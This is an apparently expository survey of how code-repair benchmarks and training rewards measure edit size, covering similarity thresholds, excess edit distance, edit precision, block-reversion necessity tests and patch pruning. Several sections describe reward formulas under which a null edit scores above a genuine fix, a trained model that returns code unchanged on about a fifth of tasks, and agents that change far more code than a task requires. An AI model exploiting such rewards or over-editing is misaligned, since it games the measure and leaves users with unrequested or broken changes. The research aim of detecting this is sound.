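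A benchmark could copy this rule by giving zero to any submission that matches the original after the scorer strips comments and layout. This in effect sets τ just above 0, so E keeps its credit and C is never zeroed, whatever the file size. The rule catches only null edits and edits to comments or layout, and it wrongly gives zero to correct submissions on tasks where the code needs no change. An evolutionary search doesn't have this last problem because the unchanged program is already in its collection.

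### Which rewrites each distance ignores

Whether B gets credit for changing half the code depends on how the scorer measures d. A scorer can first normalise both versions, converting them to a standard form that removes certain differences. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a useful list of rewrites to check against. It tests whether code models still complete programs correctly after changes that preserve meaning, including renamed variables, swapped comparisons, dead code, split lines and tabs in place of spaces.

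The table shows which rewrites each of four distances would count as change. The last two distances replace each name with a numbered placeholder, so the first variable becomes `v1` everywhere, the second becomes `v2`, and so on.

| Rewrite | Characters | Tokens, without comments or layout | Tokens, with placeholders for names | Syntax tree, with placeholders for names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New comments or spacing | Counts | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
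| Renamed variables | Counts | Counts | Ignores | Ignores |
| Redundant brackets | Counts | Counts | Counts | Usually ignores |
| Independent statements in a new order | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts, perhaps as one move |
| `a < b` written as `b > a` | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| `for` loop written as a `while` loop | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Dead code added | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |

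With placeholders, B's change share falls from 0.50 to 0, so a threshold would reject it along with the null edit. D keeps its other needless rewriting, so a bonus would still favour it over C. A model could also replace B with a rewrite from the bottom half of the table.

More elaborate representations are unaffected by a few more rewrites. Zhang and colleagues also considered control-flow graphs, which record the order in which statements can run, and dependence graphs, which record the dependencies between statements. In their analysis, changes such as swapped comparisons disturb control-flow graphs less than syntax trees. But four of the 15 operations seriously disturb all the representations they considered: adding junk code, splitting a variable's declaration from its first value, converting `do` loops, and converting `switch` statements.

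Normalising can also hide real edits. If every variable became the same placeholder, a fix that returns `y` instead of `x` would look like a null edit, which is why the placeholders are numbered. Even numbered placeholders would hide all the edits in a task that asks for better variable names. *Code Refactoring with LLM* (Tapader, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) removes the text inside string literals before counting characters, so that long messages don't distort the count. A threshold on a distance with the same normalisation would reject a submission that only corrected an error message.

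Tapader and colleagues report edit distance and similarity beside correctness and don't add them to a score. That avoids rewarding churn, but the figures are still hard to interpret. Tapader and colleagues describe similarity of about 53 to 54 per cent for Java as part of a strong balance between changing the structure and keeping the meaning, but B would have a similarity of about 50 per cent with no change to the structure at all.

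Plagiarism research provides some quantitative evidence, because students disguise copied code with cosmetic rewrites. In *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, Ebrahim and Joy (2026) removed comments, import lines and extra spacing from Java programs with six levels of disguise, then tested several measures on them. The table shows how often a disguised copy scores as more similar to its source than two independently written programs score to each other. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

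| Level of disguise | CrystalBLEU (tokens) | Syntax part of CodeBLEU | TSED (tree edit distance) | CodeBERTScore (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Comments and layout | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.916 |
| 2. Renaming | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.678 |
| 3. Changed or reordered declarations | 0.976 | 0.934 | 0.895 | 0.673 |
| 4. Reorganised functions | 0.834 | 0.790 | 0.684 | 0.592 |
| 5. Equivalent loops and conditions | 0.794 | 0.723 | 0.624 | 0.600 |
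| 6. Rewritten decision logic | 0.767 | 0.630 | 0.597 | 0.504 |

Every measure does worse from level 4 on, where a disguised copy starts to look like a new program. A bonus based on any of them would therefore heavily reward changes to loops and conditions. CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU that leaves out the most common runs of tokens, did better than the tree distance TSED at every level, so a syntax tree is not automatically a better basis for d. Ebrahim and Joy attribute TSED's weakness to its focus on structure alone, which reordered statements and added wrappers can disturb.

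CodeBERTScore did worst because it gave nearly every pair, copied or not, a similarity above 0.99. With that measure, ShinkaEvolve's threshold of 0.95 would flag almost any two programs as duplicates. A threshold chosen for one embedding model can't be relied on for another until someone has tested it there.

These results come from comparing copies with unrelated programs, so they rank disguises by how well they work but don't give the change share for each. They also show why a useful distance can't ignore every disguise. Level 4 includes splitting one function into smaller ones. A student might do that to hide a copy, but it is also how C removed the duplicated block.

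## Bug-repair benchmarks that penalise unnecessary edits

A size penalty is a dissimilarity bonus with the sign reversed, so the score falls as a submission changes more code. The table shows the scores of the five submissions to the duplicated-block task under this penalty, with q and d as before and λ = 0.5.

| Submission | q | d | Work measured: q − λd | Tests only: 1 − λd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
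| A: unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: renamed and reformatted | 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| C: extracted the helper | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D: extracted the helper and rewrote other code | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| E: removed two duplicated lines | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

*All numbers are illustrative.*

If the scorer measures the work done, C ranks first and D second. If tests are the only measure of quality, the null edit ranks first, so a benchmark with a size penalty also needs a way to reject the null edit. In bug repair, a test that fails on the original code does this.

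### Faults with a known small repair

Penalising unnecessary edits requires knowing how much change was necessary. So that the necessary change would be known, Zhu and colleagues put one or two small faults into the reference solutions of 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks with tests. The faults were changes such as `<=` in place of `<` or an off-by-one index, and they kept a faulty program only if it failed the tests. Undoing the faults repairs the program. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none touches more than two lines.

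Their main measure compares two change shares, both counted in tokens from the faulty program:

Excess edit distance = change share of the submission − change share of the known repair

A score of 0 means the submission changed as much as the known repair did. Known repairs have an average change share of 0.017, so leaving the code unchanged would score −0.017 on average, which looks better than a perfect repair's 0. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by averaging the score only over submissions that pass the tests, and they report the pass rate beside it.

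A short edit can still make code harder to follow, so they also measure added cognitive complexity, which is the submission's cognitive complexity score minus the known repair's. The score increases with each branch or loop, and increases further when these are nested.

The table shows five of the 50 model settings tested, all from models that now have successors. The last two columns show results from a second prompt, which instructed the model to preserve the original code.

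| Model | Pass rate | Excess distance | Added complexity | Pass rate, told to preserve | Excess distance, told to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Grok 4.3, high reasoning | 86.3% | 0.097 | 0.09 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, high reasoning | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.92 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
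| GPT-5, high reasoning | 71.3% | 0.438 | 3.83 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

GPT-5.5 passed on more than four-fifths of the tasks, but its excess distance was over four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models didn't always edit less. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, excess distance rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Reasoning helped some models and made others slightly worse.

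Three experienced developers then compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8 per cent of pairs and more faithful to the original in 96.9 per cent. The second result only weakly supports the measure, because an edit that changes less text preserves more of the original almost by definition. Added complexity matched the developers' preferences in only about 70 per cent of pairs.

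In a separate check of 100 passing repairs with high excess, an annotator judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. The measure is good enough for comparing models over hundreds of tasks, but any single repair with high excess could well be reasonable.

Zhu and colleagues also sorted 530 of the largest passing repairs by what the model had added. About 64 per cent contained extra validation or fallbacks, 63 per cent solved the task again in a different way, and 35 per cent changed the function's outputs or side effects. In one task, the original program wrote a separate record for each measurement of processor use, but GPT-5.5's repair wrote a single list at the end. The repair passed the tests, but would break a program that reads the file line by line. Measuring edit size can draw attention to regressions that weak tests miss.

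### Counting needed lines and repaired bugs

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores each inserted bug separately. A single distance for the whole program doesn't show which edits were needed. Language models write the bugs, and the benchmark keeps only those that make a test fail. It then puts up to four of these bugs in one program, at least three lines apart.

To decide whether a submission fixed a particular bug, the scorer takes the model's edits closest to it, applies them together with the known fixes for all the other bugs, and runs the tests. If they pass, that bug counts as fixed. Two measures follow:

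- Bug recall = bugs fixed / bugs inserted
- Edit precision = lines in the known fixes of the bugs fixed / all lines the model edited

Suppose a program contains two bugs, each with a one-line fix:

| Submission | Lines edited | Tests | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null edit | 0 | Fail | 0/0 | 0% |
| Fixes one bug | 1 | Fail | 100% | 50% |
| Fixes both bugs | 2 | Pass | 100% | 100% |
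| Fixes both bugs and rewrites 18 other lines | 20 | Pass | 10% | 100% |

*All numbers are illustrative.*

Precision alone would reward a model that makes one safe fix and stops, so the benchmark also reports recall. The published scores are slightly more lenient than this formula because they credit up to two extra lines per single-line bug if the model's own fix depends on them.

The main test set has 5,751 programs with single-line bugs, and the prompt tells the model to make minimal edits.

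| Model | Passed tests | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

The first four models differ by little more than three points in test scores but by 32 points in precision. GPT-5.1-Codex passed more than three-quarters of the tasks, but fewer than half of the lines it edited counted as needed.

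These figures somewhat overstate over-editing. Precision also covers failed submissions, so a failed attempt to fix a bug lowers the score just as a needless edit does. Chai and colleagues also removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly. With those programs included, GPT-5.1-Codex has a precision of 50.3 per cent and a pass rate of 82.0 per cent, and the ranking by precision is the same.

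The recall column also has a flaw. A program that passes every test should have all its bugs fixed, so average recall should be at least as high as the pass rate, but it is lower for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex. Chai and colleagues traced most such cases to rewrites so extensive that the scorer couldn't match the model's edits to individual bugs. For models that rewrite a lot, low recall is partly another sign of over-editing.

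On a second set of 484 programs with longer bugs, some from real repositories, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3 per cent and a precision of 60.9 per cent, compared with 68.6 and 37.1 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex. Chai and colleagues stress that the gap between models persists, since Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reach 77.8 per cent precision, but the improvement from GPT-5.1-Codex to GPT-5.5 is also large.

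When models had up to three attempts and received the test results after each, they passed more often, but their precision stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50 per cent precision.

### Asking the model to preserve the code

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original code. Zhu and colleagues' ordinary prompt ended with a request to fix and complete the function, and their second prompt added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Averaged over the 50 settings, this instruction lowered the excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131, reduced the added complexity by 26.6 per cent, and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points, from 81.5 to 83.7 per cent. The excess distance fell in every setting.

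The higher pass rate makes sense for these tasks. Every faulty program is a correct solution with one or two small faults, so a model that keeps more of the code has fewer chances to introduce a new error. Keeping more of a program with deeper problems wouldn't have the same benefit.

Stricter instructions reduced the excess further. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.123 with the ordinary prompt to 0.074 with the preservation instruction and to 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines. But the limit works well partly because no known repair in the benchmark changes more than two lines, and a user with a real bug wouldn't know the size of the repair in advance.

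Other studies had less consistent results. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked two older models for minimal changes to faulty Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 69.5 to 56.0 per cent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 56.7 to 68.0. In *CROCODIL*, giving Olmo3 7B, a small open model, a detailed list of things to leave alone made its edits slightly smaller on code from three sources and larger on code from two.

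Asking for minimal edits also affects what a benchmark measures. When Chai and colleagues left out this request, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20 per cent. A low score means that the model didn't follow an instruction if the prompt includes the request, but without it the benchmark penalises the model for breaking an unstated rule, and some users may welcome the extra validation. A benchmark that penalises edit size should therefore include the preference in its prompt, or report results with and without it, as Zhu and colleagues do.

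### Training a model to edit less

Zhu and colleagues also compared four ways of training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller repairs:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce the known repairs.
- **Rejection sampling** has the model write eight repairs per program, then trains it on the three smallest that pass.
- **Direct preference optimisation** trains it to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
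- **Reinforcement learning** scores 16 attempts per program with the reward below.

The reinforcement-learning reward is 0.1 minus the excess distance for a repair that passes, and −0.2 for one that fails. Leaving the buggy code unchanged fails, so it earns −0.2. But a correct repair with an excess distance above 0.3 earns less than that, so a model that can fix a bug only by rewriting the function would get a higher reward by making no edit.

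| Method | Pass rate, familiar faults | Pass rate, new kinds of fault | Excess distance, new kinds of fault | Change on a general coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Direct preference optimisation | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

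Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to undo the faults it had seen and little else. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination, and the tendency to make small edits carried over to real Java bugs, where a 14-billion-parameter model's excess editing fell from 0.105 to 0.074 while its pass rate fell only slightly, from 14.9 to 14.5 per cent.

The poor result for supervised fine-tuning may be due more to the training data than to the method. In *PAFT*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with extra weight on preserving stable code. They report higher pass rates than standard fine-tuning on two sets of Java bugs and, in most settings, smaller edits.

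### How a repair can be smaller than the known one

After supervised fine-tuning, the average excess on new kinds of fault was slightly negative, at −0.008 in tokens and −0.175 in lines. These averages cover only repairs that pass the tests, so the negative values must come from passing repairs that changed less than the supposedly minimal repair, not from null edits. By token count, 21.3 per cent of the model's correct repairs changed less. If about a fifth of the correct repairs changed one line fewer than the known repair and the rest matched it, the average would be about −0.2 lines, close to the reported figure.

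The most likely explanation is that the known repair isn't always minimal. It undoes every inserted fault, but the benchmark checks only that the program fails its tests when all the faults are present. If a program has two faults and the tests detect only one, a submission can pass by fixing only that one. Zhu and colleagues' results with exactly one fault per program fit this explanation, because the excess after supervised fine-tuning was almost zero (−0.001).

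A negative excess therefore does not show that a repair is better, and in some cases it probably means that a fault remains. Checking that each fault makes the tests fail on its own, as Chai and colleagues do with single-line bugs before combining them, would remove much of this problem. The average also leaves out the 54 per cent of programs that the model failed to repair.

### The size penalty in CROCODIL

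CROCODIL is a training method for models that edit code written by other models. The researchers collected pull requests to Rust projects, had several models rewrite the original functions, and asked each model to make the developer's change to every version. Three of the four open models made smaller edits to their own code than to any other model's. The fourth, Olmo3 7B, made the largest edits overall, so the researchers chose it for training.

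The size part of the reward is

R_sim = 1 / (1 + α × D_m / D_h)

where D_m is the size of the model's edit, D_h is the size of the developer's, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Size is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1), so a null edit has D_m = 1. A developer's edit of 49 characters on 9 lines has D_h = 50 × 10 = 500. With α = 1, a null edit then earns 1 / (1 + 1/500), or 0.998, and an edit of the developer's size earns 0.5. On its own, this reward would train a model to do nothing.

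*CROCODIL* multiplies it by a second reward for working code:

R_exec = 0.2 × (the code builds) + 0.4 × (share of old tests passed) + 0.4 × (share of new tests passed)

The old tests are regression tests, and the new ones are fail-first tests. Unchanged code that builds still earns 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 here. The multiplication therefore reduces the reward for doing nothing but doesn't remove it. With α = 1, a null edit would earn 0.60 in total, more than the 0.50 for a perfect edit of the developer's size. The researchers used α = 0.33, which puts the perfect edit ahead:

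| Submission | D_m | R_sim at α = 0.33 | R_exec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null edit that builds | 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Correct, same size as the developer's | 500 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Correct, 99 characters on 19 lines | 2,000 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Developer's size, builds but fails the new tests | 500 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Developer's size, doesn't build | 500 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

*Illustrative submissions, scored with the published formula.*

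If a failed edit won't build, attempting one has a higher expected score than a null edit only when the chance of success is above about 80 per cent. If a failed edit still builds and passes the old tests, the threshold is about 50 per cent. Before training, Olmo3 7B passed all the tests on only 12 to 24 per cent of tasks, depending on who had written the code, so where unchanged code builds, leaving it alone often had the higher expected score.

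The trained model returned the code unchanged on 19.94 per cent of tasks. The incentive to do this was weaker than it appears from the table, because only 19 to 37 per cent of those unchanged functions built. The rest probably failed because the pull request had changed the code around them. The trained model also sometimes skipped small but necessary changes. In one task that required replacing the error type `LexError` with `Reject`, the untrained model made the change but the trained model kept `LexError`.

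Training was still useful. On code written by Qwen3.5, the average edit shrank from 413 characters to 233, and the share of tasks that passed every test rose from 16.9 to 19.1 per cent. The pass rate rose on code from all four other models and fell only on Olmo3 7B's own code, from 24.1 to 20.3 per cent.

Training roughly halved the size of the edits, but this headline result includes null edits and failures. On tasks that the model solved both before and after training, the average edit shrank less, by 20 per cent on Qwen3.5's code and 33 per cent on GPT-OSS's. On Olmo3.1 32B's code, it grew slightly, from 94 to 96 characters.

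### Penalties that don't reward doing nothing

One simple correction to the formula is to stop rewarding edits for being smaller than the developer's. If every edit up to size D_h received the same R_sim of 0.75, a null edit that builds would score 0.45 in total, no more than an edit of the developer's size that builds but fails the new tests. In those cases, attempting a fix would not lower the score.

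Ke and colleagues go further by applying the edit-size penalty only to correct repairs. A wrong repair or an unchanged program earns 0. A correct repair earns 1 minus a penalty based on its size relative to the model's other correct attempts at the same program. The penalty applies only when at least 80 per cent of all the model's attempts at that program are correct. In their best setting it is at most 0.05, so even the largest correct repair earns at least 0.95 and the model gains nothing by leaving a bug in place.

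They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with this reward and, separately, with a reward for correctness alone. The "small repairs" columns give the share of attempts that were correct and changed no more lines than the known repair.

| Training | Python, correct | Python, small repairs | Verilog, correct | Verilog, small repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
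| Correctness with size penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding correctness alone made over-editing much worse, especially in Verilog. The small penalty reversed this without lowering the pass rate. Most of the Verilog bugs were inserted automatically by the same kind of method used for the training data, so the 68.1 per cent result may not hold for bugs that people write.

### When a small edit is the right target

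A minimal edit is a good target when the error sits in one place, the surrounding code is correct and the fix fits the existing design. Inserted bugs meet these conditions by construction. Zhu and colleagues exclude refactoring and new features from their benchmark for this reason, and Chai and colleagues leave out defects that need a design change, because nobody can insert one by editing a few lines. Their results therefore don't show whether models over-edit on harder repairs.

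A minimal edit is the wrong target for refactoring because unchanged code passes every behavioural test. Even with a structural check, the right edit size depends on the task. A rename may require changes to dozens of files, so a model that stops early produces a smaller but worse edit.

Some bugs need a redesign, but a penalty on edit size favours a smaller patch. Suppose a shop's software stores prices as floating-point numbers, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly, and one invoice comes out a penny short. Rounding the total on that invoice takes one line and makes the failing test pass. Storing every price as a whole number of pennies changes each function that handles money, but it prevents the same error elsewhere.

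Measuring size against the developer's edit helps only partly. If the developer did the redesign, a submission that does the same gets no penalty under the excess-distance formula, but the one-line patch has a negative excess and still scores better. Setting negative values to zero would leave the two tied. To put the redesign ahead, the benchmark needs a test on a second invoice that the patch doesn't round.

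## Repository patches: testing which edits are needed

Inserted bugs come with a known small repair, but nobody knows the smallest correct fix for most issues in a real repository, so researchers usually compare a patch's size with that of the developer's patch. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 28 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard from November 2025, counting only the tasks that each system solved. All 28 changed more lines than the developers did. The median system changed 122 per cent more lines and edited 13 per cent more files. Its patches also had 44 per cent higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code.

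Part of this surplus has little to do with the fix. The system with the largest patches exceeded the size of the developers' patches by an average of 15,143 per cent, and 320 of its 341 successful patches edited tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. Developers' commits aren't minimal either. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that only 22 to 38 per cent of the changed lines in a bug-fixing commit contribute to the fix. Excluding tests and documentation, the share is at least 60 per cent.

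Luo and colleagues also grouped the systems by whether their prompts asked for small patches. On average, patches were 209 per cent larger than the developers' when the prompt asked explicitly, 191 per cent larger when it gave no such instruction, and 50 per cent larger when it gave only implicit guidance. Luo and colleagues conclude that prompt wording barely affects patch size, but the comparison can't establish that because the systems also differ in their models and methods. For example, systems that revised a patch over several rounds produced patches 406 per cent larger than the developers', compared with 96 per cent for the rest. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the prompt, edits became smaller in every model setting, although their tasks were single functions.

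### Reverting one block at a time

A size ratio doesn't show which lines are surplus. Goel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, test each part of a patch by taking it out. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, starts from a patch that already solves the task:

1. Replay the agent's recorded edits to find which step wrote each line.
2. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and a new file is one block.
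3. Revert one block to the original code and leave the others in place.
4. Rerun the task's fail-first and regression tests. The block counts as needed if any test fails.
5. Put the block back and repeat with the next one.

Necessity precision is the share of blocks that the tests need:

Necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

Suppose the task is to let a report show times in the user's time zone. The agent's patch has five blocks, and the fail-first test requests a report in Tokyo time.

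| Block | Effect of reverting it | Tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imports the time-zone library | The conversion code refers to a missing name | Fail | Needed |
| 2. Adds a `zone` parameter to the formatting function | The caller passes an argument that the function doesn't accept | Fail | Needed |
| 3. Converts the time | The report shows the wrong hour | Fail | Needed |
| 4. Passes the user's zone to the function | The report uses the default zone | Fail | Needed |
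| 5. Rejects dates before 1970 | Nothing that the tests can detect | Pass | Unneeded |

*Invented example.*

The necessity precision is 4/5, or 0.8. It would be the same if the fifth block had 40 lines instead of two, since each block counts once. Goel and colleagues tried weighting blocks by length, which barely changed the ranking of models.

A null edit has no blocks, so its necessity precision would be 0/0, but the method grades only patches that already solve the task.

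A patch with a single code block scores 1 automatically, because reverting that block restores the faulty program. Half of the developers' patches have only one block. An agent can also score 1 by rewriting a whole function in one unbroken stretch, since this produces a single block. The method can detect unnecessary edits only when unchanged lines separate them from the needed edit.

### Larger patches, but mostly needed code

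Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote with GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent. Of these, 6,728 solve tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The other 932 solve tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks, mostly new features, in five programming languages.

As noted earlier, the median model on SWE-bench Verified changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. That figure includes the agents' tests but not the developers', which SWE-bench stores separately. When Goel and colleagues counted only code, the median ratio was 0.86, so the typical model changed slightly less code than the developers did.

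| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Successful agent patches | 6,728 | 932 |
| Mean necessity precision of agents' code | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| Mean necessity precision of developers' code | 0.864 | 0.785 |
| Share of extra edits that are tests | 61% | 26% |
| Share of extra edits that are code | 21% | 58% |
| Share of extra edits that are documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Correlation between a model's success rate and its necessity precision | −0.10 | −0.59 |

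"Extra edits" here means all unneeded blocks and all edits to test files. The scorer resets test files before it runs SWE-bench's tests, so reverting an agent's test can't change the result. The 61 per cent therefore describes what the extra edits consist of, and doesn't show that the agents' tests are useless.

Many of the agents' tests are useful. Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small artificial bugs into patched code from 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68 per cent of the bugs, including 102 that the benchmark's own tests missed. The benchmark's tests caught 77 per cent, and the existing regression tests in the same files as the agents' tests caught 46 per cent.

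On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers did, four showed no significant difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks (80.6 and 81.4 per cent), but Claude left an average of 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, and no model left significantly less than the developers did.

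Researchers disagree about where the unneeded code comes from. Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (*TRIM*, 2026) attribute it to leftovers from the agent's search for a solution. In one Linux kernel repair, an agent changed 21 lines over three rounds of testing, but only three of those lines were necessary. Goel and colleagues, however, traced 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks to steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging, and 83 per cent to steps in which it was writing the intended fix.

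Part of the conflict may come from different labels. If an agent writes a repair, sees it fail, and leaves it in place while trying another, Mathai and colleagues would call the abandoned repair a leftover, whereas Goel and colleagues could classify the step that wrote it as a fix. Unneeded code can be harmful under either account, but the two suggest different remedies. A tool can easily delete debugging statements, while a model that writes unrequested behaviour into its fix may need different training.

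### When the tests miss needed code

A block counts as unneeded if the tests still pass without it, so weak tests make useful code look unneeded. Under the benchmark's tests, 33 per cent of the developers' own code blocks count as unneeded. The developers' mean necessity precision is still 0.864 because it is averaged over patches, and the many single-block patches score 1. On SWE-bench Pro, which has larger patches, the developers' mean was only about 0.5.

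Weak tests also let through patches that behave differently from the developer's. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* found additional tests that exposed such a difference in 29.6 per cent of the patches that had passed the benchmark's own tests. In 27 per cent of the cases inspected, the difference arose because the agent's patch changed more behaviour than the developer's.

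Goel and colleagues used a similar technique to check blocks that the tests had called unneeded. A language model wrote short scripts that call the changed code. The researchers ran each script on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's version. They did this for 3,559 code blocks:

| Result | Share of blocks | Stricter verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's version behaves like the full patch | 35.5% | Needed |
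| The developer's version behaves like the patch without the block | 44.6% | Unneeded |
| The developer's version matches neither, or the evidence is mixed | 8.5% | Unneeded |
| Removing the block makes no visible difference | 11.5% | Unneeded |

More than a third of the supposedly unneeded blocks reproduced something the developer had done, and nearly half made a change the developer hadn't. In the time-zone example, the fifth block would belong to the second group if the developer's version accepted dates before 1970.

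The agents' mean is 2.3 percentage points higher than the developers' under the tests alone, but 4.5 points lower under the stricter check (0.925 against 0.970).

But the stricter check favours developers by design, because it counts a block as needed if removing it makes the program behave less like the developer's version. Any block in the developer's own patch that affects the scripts' output therefore passes, whether or not the task required it. Goel and colleagues also tried counting any block that changes behaviour as needed, whoever wrote it. Under this rule, which accepts unrequested behaviour, the agents again scored slightly higher than the developers, at 0.978 against 0.970. The data therefore don't settle whether agents write more unneeded code than developers, but they do show that patch size greatly exaggerates the difference.

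The necessity test is still better than block size at finding code that a developer probably wouldn't have written. Goel and colleagues looked for blocks that were not in any function the developer had changed. Given one such block and one from elsewhere, the test would identify the first about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 48 per cent for block size. Human reviewers haven't yet judged whether they would delete the blocks that the test flags.

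### Blocks that depend on each other

Reverting one block at a time can give the wrong answer when two blocks do the same job. Suppose a program crashes on an empty list, and an agent adds a check both in the function that uses the list and in the code that calls it. Either check alone prevents the crash, so the tests pass when either one is reverted, and the necessity precision is 0/2. But reverting both would bring the crash back, so the patch does need one of them.

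The opposite error occurs when two useless blocks depend on each other. If an agent needlessly renames a variable in two blocks, reverting only one of them makes the names mismatch. The tests fail whichever block is reverted, so the rename gets a necessity precision of 2/2.

Mathai and colleagues handle such cases better by removing edits in groups and keeping each successful removal. Their program first tries removing everything the agent wrote between two test runs, then all the edits to one file, then single edits. It can repeat each stage until no more edits can be removed. Once it has deleted one of the duplicate checks, it keeps the other because the code now needs it. It can also remove both halves of the renaming together if they fall in the same group. The program shortened four agents' repairs to the Linux kernel by 17.9 to 32.9 per cent. A single pass produced the same patch as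 repeated passes 96.4 per cent of the time.

Neither method detects whether a different solution would have been shorter. One patch that Luo and colleagues examined handled four settings with four nearly identical `if` blocks. A program might need all four blocks, which would give the patch a necessity precision of 1, even though a single loop would do the same work.

### What pruning takes with it

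An agent could use the same idea to clean up its patch before submitting it. The benchmark's hidden tests aren't available at that point, so Goel and colleagues tried pruning with the tests the agent could see. They permanently removed a block whenever those tests still passed without it, but always kept at least one code block. They also asked models to justify each part of their own patches and delete what they couldn't justify.

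| Method | Code blocks removed | Of these, needed | Share of unneeded blocks found | Patches that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews its own patch | 1,238 | 34% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 997 | 60% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests and regression tests | 863 | 54% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Pruning with regression tests alone | 1,220 | 78% | 45.3% | 80.0% |

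*"Needed" follows the stricter check. The first row covers 6,345 patches and the others 2,495.*

Pruning with both kinds of test found about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of those mistakes involved behaviour that neither kind of test exercised. Pruning with regression tests alone did worst because they don't check the new fix, so it could be deleted.

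The pass rates in the last three rows also look better than they should, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one code block, which the procedure never removes, so all the failures must come from the other 1,027. With both kinds of test, pruning broke about 270 of those, or roughly one in four.

Mean necessity precision nevertheless rose from 0.936 to 0.975. If a patch has two needed blocks and one unneeded block, and pruning removes one of each, the measure rises from 2/3 to 1/1 even though the patch may no longer work. Necessity precision, like edit precision in bug repair, therefore needs to be paired with a measure of completeness.

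It was safer to delete only the blocks that both pruning and the model's own review selected. Of the 2,344 patches where Goel and colleagues could compare the two methods, 98.3 per cent still passed after these deletions, but this approach found only 27 per cent of the unneeded code. Stopping the agent when its own tests first passed helped very little, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

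Luo and colleagues trained a model to rewrite finished patches more concisely, using pairs of long and short patches. In their system, RECAP, the model can replace the four `if` blocks with a loop, which deletion can't do. They tested it on patches from four repair systems:

| | Before | After RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average lines changed, relative to developers | +242% | +4% |
| Tasks solved by Agentless | 254 | 258 |
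| Tasks solved by SWE-agent | 333 | 357 |
| Tasks solved by Moatless | 354 | 350 |
| Tasks solved by OpenHands | 359 | 363 |

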